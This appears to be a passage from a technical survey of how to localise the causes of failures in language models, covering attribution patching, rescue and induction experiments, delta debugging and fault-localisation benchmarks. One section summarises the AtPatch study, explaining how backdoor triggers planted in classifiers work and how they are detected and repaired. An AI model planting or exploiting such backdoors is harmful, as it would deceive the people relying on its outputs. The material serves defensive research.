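Estimates for individual SAE features seem to be more accurate. At two layers of GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found a correlation of at least 0.9996 between the first-order estimates and the exact effects. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) also found good agreement in Pythia-70M, except in the first MLP layer and the early internal states, where attribution underestimated the effects. Integrated gradients with ten points improved those estimates. These results are encouraging for OpenAI's method, but the models were small and the researchers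 measured effects on the next token rather than on whole completions.

Averaging over many pairs of outputs doesn't necessarily remove attribution errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) that attribution often misjudges the same component in the same direction on many prompts. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The researchers measured some effects exactly and used the errors they found to correct other estimates. This reduced the error in estimates of components' average effects by 75–79% on factual questions, but increased it by 52% for one model on a names task.

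Direct ablation avoids the approximation but requires too many runs to use on more than a shortlist. Measuring two million features on both completions of 35 pairs would take 140 million runs, compared with 7,000 for the top 100 features. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the highest-ranked components this way, then intervening on random groups of the remaining components to estimate whether attribution missed any important ones.

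## Which interventions show that a component caused the failure?

Attribution only approximates the effect of an ablation, so the components it ranks highest may not have caused the failure. To find out whether one of them did, a researcher has to ablate it or patch in its activation from another run. With a matched pair of runs, the researcher can patch in either direction.

### Rescue and induction

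A rescue tries to turn a failed run into a successful one. The researcher runs the failed and successful prompts and stores the suspected component's activations from both. They then rerun the failed prompt, replacing the component's activation at a chosen token with the stored value from the successful run. They record whether the answer becomes correct, or how much more probable the correct answer becomes. Induction copies the activation from the failed run into the successful one to test whether that run then fails.

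A rescue shows that the component's original activation was necessary for the failure, because the model would have succeeded without it. An induction shows that the activation is sufficient for a failure when everything else is as it was in the successful run. The two tests can disagree. In this invented example, components A and B are both active in the failed run and both inactive in the successful one:

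| The model fails when | Turning A off in the failed run | Turning A on in the successful run |
|---|---|---|
| A is active | rescues it | induces a failure |
| A and B are both active | rescues it | changes nothing |
| at least one is active | changes nothing | induces a failure |

A researcher who tried only rescues would miss A's role in the last row, and one who tried only inductions would miss it in the second row. Removing the "keys" feature from GPT-2 small tested only for a rescue.

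Correcting a failed run by patching in activations from a successful one locates the cause only if the patch is small. Replacing the whole state at the last token after the final layer always reproduces the successful run's next-token scores. When both prompts have the same right answer, this corrects every failure but doesn't show which component caused it. When the right answers differ, the patched model outputs the answer to the other prompt.

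Even a small patch may not show where the error began. If a component in layer 5 goes wrong and a component in layer 20 passes the error on, patching either one can restore the right answer. The researcher can then patch the layer 5 component while holding the layer 20 component at its value from the failed run. If the answer stays wrong, the error travels through the layer 20 component.

A patch can also change an answer without transferring the content the researcher intended. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied models that answer questions from stored facts about a user. In Qwen3-8B, they patched the activations of ten late-layer features from one question into an unrelated one. This changed the model's most likely next token in 110 of 200 cases, while patching other features from the same layers changed it in none. But the model never switched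 to the other question's answer, so the ten features seem to carry something the answer depends on rather than the answer itself.

### Random components and general damage

Interventions sometimes rescue a wrong answer by luck. On a four-option question, an intervention that makes the model choose at random will produce the right answer about a quarter of the time. To measure the rate of lucky rescues, the researcher repeats the intervention on random components of the same type, in the same layer, with changes of about the same size. Only rescues beyond that rate are evidence about the suspected component.

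The researcher also has to count the successes that the intervention breaks. Suppose an ablation repairs 70% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. On 1,000 questions with 300 failures, it repairs 210 answers and breaks 70. With only 100 failures, it repairs 70 and breaks 90, which lowers overall accuracy.

Li, Liu and colleagues (August 2026) used both kinds of control in *Reachability Is Not Realization*. They studied questions where a model ranks the correct option first when scoring a list of options, but gives a wrong answer when it has to write one. They chose which failures to study before intervening. The pattern met their criterion in only 27 of 284 combinations of model and task.

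In six cases, with models of 0.5 billion to 31 billion parameters, silencing all the neurons in one layer's MLP block repaired 67.6–92.0% of the failures. Silencing the attention heads in the same layer repaired 0–36%. On separate questions that the models had answered correctly, silencing the MLP block broke 0–12% of the answers. The block is therefore a shared component that contributes to the failures but that most successes don't need. In Gemma 4 31B, for example, silencing the MLP block in layer 39 repaired 90% of 120 failures and broke 4.2% of 120 successes, while silencing the attention heads repaired none of the failures.

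The harmful part of a block was sometimes small. In four of six cases, silencing 32 selected neurons achieved at least 87.5% of the repair achieved by silencing the whole block, while silencing 32 random neurons achieved little. In the other two cases, silencing the selected neurons achieved only 5.6% and 34.3% of the whole-block repair.

Li and colleagues then tested rescue and induction together. They pushed the block's activity along a fixed direction to repair failures, and in the opposite direction to cause failures on questions the model had answered correctly. They tried pushes of strength 2, 4 and 8 and reported each result at a selected strength, which may inflate the rates somewhat. Each case had 20 to 40 failures and 40 successes, and two of the six cases differ from those in the silencing test.

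| Model and subject | Failures rescued | Strength | Failures induced | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, logic | 95.0% | 4 | 97.5% | 4 |
| Gemma 4 12B (QAT version), logic | 97.5% | 8 | 95.0% | 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, logic | 92.5% | 4 | 27.5% | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, science | 91.7% | 8 | 32.5% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, physical common sense | 42.5% | 4 | 90.0% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, physical common sense | 70.0% | 8 | 10.0% | 8 |

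In Llama-3.2-3B, equally strong pushes rescued nearly all the failures but induced only a third as many. We would expect this if the failure requires the block's activity but usually requires other conditions too. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the pushes induced more failures than they rescued. This could mean that its failures also have other causes, but the push that induced failures was twice as strong as the one that rescued them.

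High induction rates are easier to achieve than high rescue rates, because a model can be wrong in many ways and right in only one. A high induction rate is stronger evidence that the component caused the failure when random pushes of equal strength do much less damage. The model should also still rank the right option first after the push, since otherwise the push has created a different failure from the one under study.

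### Delaying K in the invented runs

In the seven invented runs, the model commits to an answer (K) before looking up the fact (L) in every failure and after looking it up in every success. To test whether the early commitment causes the failures, we can delay it.

Suppose that in F1, K is in layer 20 and becomes active at token 12 of the prompt, while L is in layer 5 and becomes active at token 14. We run F1 again, hold K at its usual inactive value at tokens 12 and 13, and release it at token 14. L still becomes active at token 14, because K is in a later layer. If K were in an earlier layer than L, holding it inactive might delay L, and we would have to check L at every token before releasing K.

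If K's trigger was present only at token 12, K may stay inactive after we release it, in which case we have removed K rather than delayed it. To delay K, we copy its stored activation from token 12 into token 14.

If F1 now succeeds, the change could be due to the order in which K and L became active or just to the amount of K's activity. To tell which, we can leave K alone at tokens 12 and 13 and suppress it for two tokens after L becomes active. This suppresses K for just as long but leaves the early commitment in place, so F1 should still fail if the order matters. We can also suppress a different component at tokens 12 and 13 to check whether general damage explains the result.

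To induce the failure, we take P4, the successful run that matches F1, and copy K's activation into a token before L becomes active. If P4 then fails, committing early is enough to cause the failure in that run. If the early commitment is only a side effect of odd wording, neither delaying K in F1 nor activating it earlier in P4 will change whether the run succeeds.

### Narrowing down many differences

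F1 and P4 differ only in the order of two components, but a real matched pair may differ in thousands of activations. Patching these activations one at a time misses failures that depend on two components together, and even eight components have 256 subsets to test.

Programmers use delta debugging to narrow down a large set of possible causes. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) describes the standard procedure and applies it to the parts of a program. For a model, we can start with the successful run, copy in the failed run's activations for some of the components that differ, and check whether the model then fails. Copying in the activations for all of these components must produce the failure, because the search starts from a set that causes it and looks for a smaller one.

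1. Split the components into two groups and test each group. If one group produces the failure by itself, keep only that group and start again.
2. If neither does, test each group's complement, which is everything except that group. If a complement produces the failure, drop the group it left out and start again with one group fewer, but at least two.
3. If no complement does either, split the components into twice as many groups and repeat. Stop when every group is a single component and none can be dropped.

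Suppose eight components differ and the model fails only when components 1 and 8 both have their values from the failed run. The search goes like this:

| Components copied from the failed run | Does the model fail? | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | no | split into four groups |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, then 7–8 | no | test complements |
| all except 1–2 | no | test the next complement |
| all except 3–4 | yes | drop 3 and 4 |
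| 1, 2, 7, 8 | yes | drop 5 and 6 |
| 1, 2, 7, then 8, each alone | no | test complements |
| 2, 7, 8 | no | test the next complement |
| 1, 7, 8 | yes | drop 2 |
| 1, 8 | yes | drop 7 |

Neither 1 nor 8 alone produces the failure, so the search stops with both. The table omits repeated tests. The full procedure takes 28 tests, but 12 repeat earlier ones, so a researcher who stores the results needs to run only 16.

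These steps follow Tao and Xue's example, an eight-line program that prints "10" instead of "7". The search ends with line 8, which prints the wrong number, and line 1, which the program needs to compile. Line 1 isn't faulty, but the failure can't appear without it. Similarly, component 1 could read the question, which the model must do to give any answer, right or wrong.

The resulting set is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any one component makes the failure disappear. Removing two components together might still leave the failure in place, so the set isn't necessarily the smallest that produces it.

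### How interactions mislead the search

Delta debugging handles a pair like 1 and 8, but other interactions violate two of the three assumptions Tao and Xue list for it.

Unambiguity means that if two sets of components each produce the failure, the components they share also produce it. This is false when the failure is overdetermined, such as when component 1 and component 8 can each cause it alone. The search finds that components 1–4 produce the failure, narrows them down to component 1, and never returns to component 8. Patching component 1 alone won't rescue the failed run, because component 8 can still cause the failure.

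Monotonicity means that adding components to a set that produces the failure never makes the failure disappear. Many versions of the search rely on this to save time. When a set doesn't produce the failure, they skip all its subsets.

Suppose component 8 causes the failure on its own, component 7 counteracts it, and component 1 switches off component 7. Copying in 7 and 8 produces no failure, so a search that assumes monotonicity never tests 8 by itself. It returns 1 and 8, wrongly implicating component 1. The full search tests component 8 alone and finds that it causes the failure.

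Tao and Xue estimate from earlier tests how well monotonicity holds, and skip tests more often when it seems to hold well. Their method took 59.2% less time on programs than one existing tool and 22.0% less than another. It reduces the risk of skipping an important test but doesn't remove it.

### When the same test gives different results

The third assumption, consistency, is that each test has a definite result. This is false when the model picks tokens partly at random.

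Suppose the model in the eight-component example fails 60% of the time when components 1 and 8 are both copied in. The search reaches the right pair only if the model fails in four separate tests. If each set is tested once, the chance of this is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If the model also fails 10% of the time without the pair, there is a 72% chance of a failure in at least one of the other 12 tests, which could make the search discard a component that matters.

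*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, July 2026) addresses this problem in two simulated physical systems. One is an elevator controller that searches partly at random for the best elevator to send, and the other is a mobile robot whose simulator gives slightly different results on each run. A failing elevator test can include a full day's traffic with thousands of passengers, and the aim is to find a shorter test that still fails.

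One method for shortening a failing test first groups the original test's failures by similarity and picks the most common kind. It then runs each shortened test 30 times and compares the results with the original's. Fisher's exact test checks whether the failure still occurs about as often, and the Mann–Whitney U test checks whether the failures still look alike. A faster version runs each shortened test once and does the full check only if the failure doesn't appear, or before accepting a final result.

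In the elevator study, the shortened tests reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that this is because shortening a test removes events that add irrelevant randomness. Selection may also have raised the failure rate, because the method rejects candidates that fail much less often but keeps those that fail more often.

Their method trims events from the start of a test and doesn't touch internal components, but its repeated runs and its grouping of failures would carry over to patching. If a model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, a patch that makes it say "Melbourne" has removed one failure and created another. But with only thirty runs and a failure rate of 60%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a patch that lowers the rate to 50% could easily go unnoticed. When the answer is a single token, a researcher can avoid this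 problem by reading that token's probability directly from the model.

### Comparing attention patterns in AtPatch

Delta debugging also inspired *AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a method for repairing transformers while they run. It trains a detector on pairs of normal and faulty attention patterns, then uses it to find and correct the faulty part of a new pattern. Unlike delta debugging, it doesn't search through subsets of components.

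The study covered two kinds of fault, backdoors and unfairness, in models that classify images or table rows. An attacker plants a backdoor during training so that a small trigger, such as a patch in the corner of an image, makes the model choose the class the attacker wants. A model is unfair if its prediction changes when only a protected attribute, such as age, changes.

An attention map is a table of how much each token draws on every other token, and each column shows how much attention one token receives. In a preliminary experiment, Weng and colleagues set the trigger's columns to zero for 100 images on which a backdoor attack had worked. The attack then worked on only 3 of them. When they instead zeroed the other columns one at a time, it still worked on an average of 99.3 images.

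This comparison is uneven and may make the rescue look more specific than it is. The trigger's columns had an average weight of 0.71, so zeroing them removed most of the model's attention, while zeroing any other column removed little. Stopping the attack also doesn't necessarily restore the correct class, so the later accuracy tests are more informative.

To build the training pairs, Weng and colleagues first reconstruct the trigger by searching for the smallest pattern that reliably makes the model choose a suspected class. They add it to clean images and label its columns as faulty. For unfairness, they change the protected attribute and label its column if the prediction changes. When the detector later flags a column in a new input, the method replaces it with the average column from clean data and rescales the rest of each row:

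new weight = old weight × (1 − replacement weight) ÷ (1 − faulty weight)

Replacing a trigger's weight of 0.71 with 0.05 multiplies the other weights in that row by 0.95 / 0.29, or about 3.3. If the detector flags nothing, the model runs unchanged.

The backdoors worked more than 95% of the time before the repair and 0.46% of the time on average after it, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.1%. In a model that predicts from census data, the share of predictions that changed when only age was altered fell from 19.04% to 0.11%.

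The method depends on knowing which tokens to label. A trigger or a protected attribute is a definite part of the input, but the cause of an ordinary wrong answer from a language model often isn't. The repair also shows which token receives too much attention, but not which components learned to attend to it.

### Checking a method against real failures

An evaluator needs failures with known causes to measure how often a localisation method is right. Mao and colleagues found some in assistants with long-term memory. These assistants work in three stages: Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage adds, updates or deletes stored facts, and Read answers a question from what is stored. An error at any stage can cause a wrong answer. In one case, the smallest Qwen3 model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

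The record of stored facts often shows which stage failed. If the fact never entered the memory, Write failed. If it entered but a later update corrupted it, Manage failed. If it was still intact when the model answered wrongly, Read failed.

Mao and colleagues chose 30 internal features for each stage, using runs where that stage had worked. For each wrong answer, they repeated the Read stage three times and ablated a different stage's features each time. They attributed the failure to the stage for which ablation lowered the answer's probability most.

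This method identified the right stage in 76.2% of 193 natural failures of Qwen3-8B. Always choosing Read, the most common stage, would be right 41% of the time by the paper's own counts, although the paper gives this baseline as 51.0%. A language model that read the full record of each case was right in 73.1% of cases, only six fewer than the method. The method did worse with a smaller model (57.1%) and a larger one (70.4%).

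Some of its apparent errors may be due to incorrect labels. A language model helped assign the labels, and it agreed with human reviewers on 79–84% of the cases they checked, depending on the dataset.

The method ablates the Write features during Read, which measures how much the wrong answer relies on them. This reliance turns out to be a useful sign of where the fault is, but measuring it doesn't directly test whether Write caused the failure. If Write never stored a fact, no change during Read can restore it. A direct test would be to add the missing fact to the memory and ask the question again.

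Strengthening the features was a poor way to repair the system. Multiplying the Write and Read features by five raised the share of facts recalled from 90.0% to 93.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model, but lowered it from 83.8% to 21.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Artificial faults and planted failures

Researchers often plant faults because creating a known cause is easier than finding one. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (2017), Pearson, Campos and colleagues tested whether methods that do well on artificial program faults also do well on real ones. They used 310 real bugs from open-source Java projects and 2,995 artificial faults, made by altering the statements that developers had changed to fix those bugs.

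They compared seven methods. Five, including Tarantula, Ochiai and D\*, score each statement by how often failing and passing tests run it. The other two, Metallaxis and MUSE, make small changes to a statement and check whether the test results change, which makes them the closest equivalent to intervening on a model. For five of the seven methods, the table shows the faulty statement's average position in the ranking as a share of all statements, where lower is better.

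| Method | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 4.32% | 7.53% |
| D\* | 5.10% | 4.04% |
| Ochiai | 5.14% | 4.05% |
| Tarantula | 5.69% | 4.29% |
| MUSE | 7.81% | 20.61% |

Metallaxis had the best average on artificial faults and the second worst on real ones. Pearson and colleagues also checked ten comparisons from earlier research, such as the claim that Ochiai is better than Tarantula. Seven held on the artificial faults, but on the real ones four were reversed and six showed no significant difference.

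One reason is that many artificial faults take only one small change to undo. If the researcher creates a fault by turning *a* + *b* into *a* − *b*, a method that tries small changes will soon reverse it, and every failing test will pass. Almost none of the real faults could be undone this way. About 10% of the real faults also involved statements that the tool couldn't alter, so Metallaxis ranked those statements last, which greatly worsened its average. On a typical real fault, it ranked the faulty statement slightly higher than the other methods did.

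Failures planted in models could mislead in the same way. If a researcher creates a failure by changing one neuron, restoring that neuron will repair it, and a method that ablates or patches one component at a time has a good chance of finding it. But a failure the model learned in training may involve many components across many layers. Pearson and colleagues studied only programs, so their result is a reason for caution but doesn't measure how large this problem is in models.

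For one of the six cases in their silencing test, Li and colleagues created the failures by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, which means deleting its smallest weights. That case had the highest repair rate, 92.0%, and was the only one where silencing the block broke none of the healthy answers. However, the repairs for deliberately created failures are not always concentrated in one block. When they pruned Qwen2.5-7B, the repairs were spread across layers 12 and 16.

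An evaluator can make planted failures harder to locate by spreading them over several layers, or by planting two causes that each produce the same wrong answer. Even then, developers shouldn't choose a method for natural failures based on its score on planted ones. The true location of a natural failure may be unknown, but an evaluator can still measure how many new failures an intervention at the suggested component fixes, how many successes it breaks, and how both numbers compare with the same intervention on random components.
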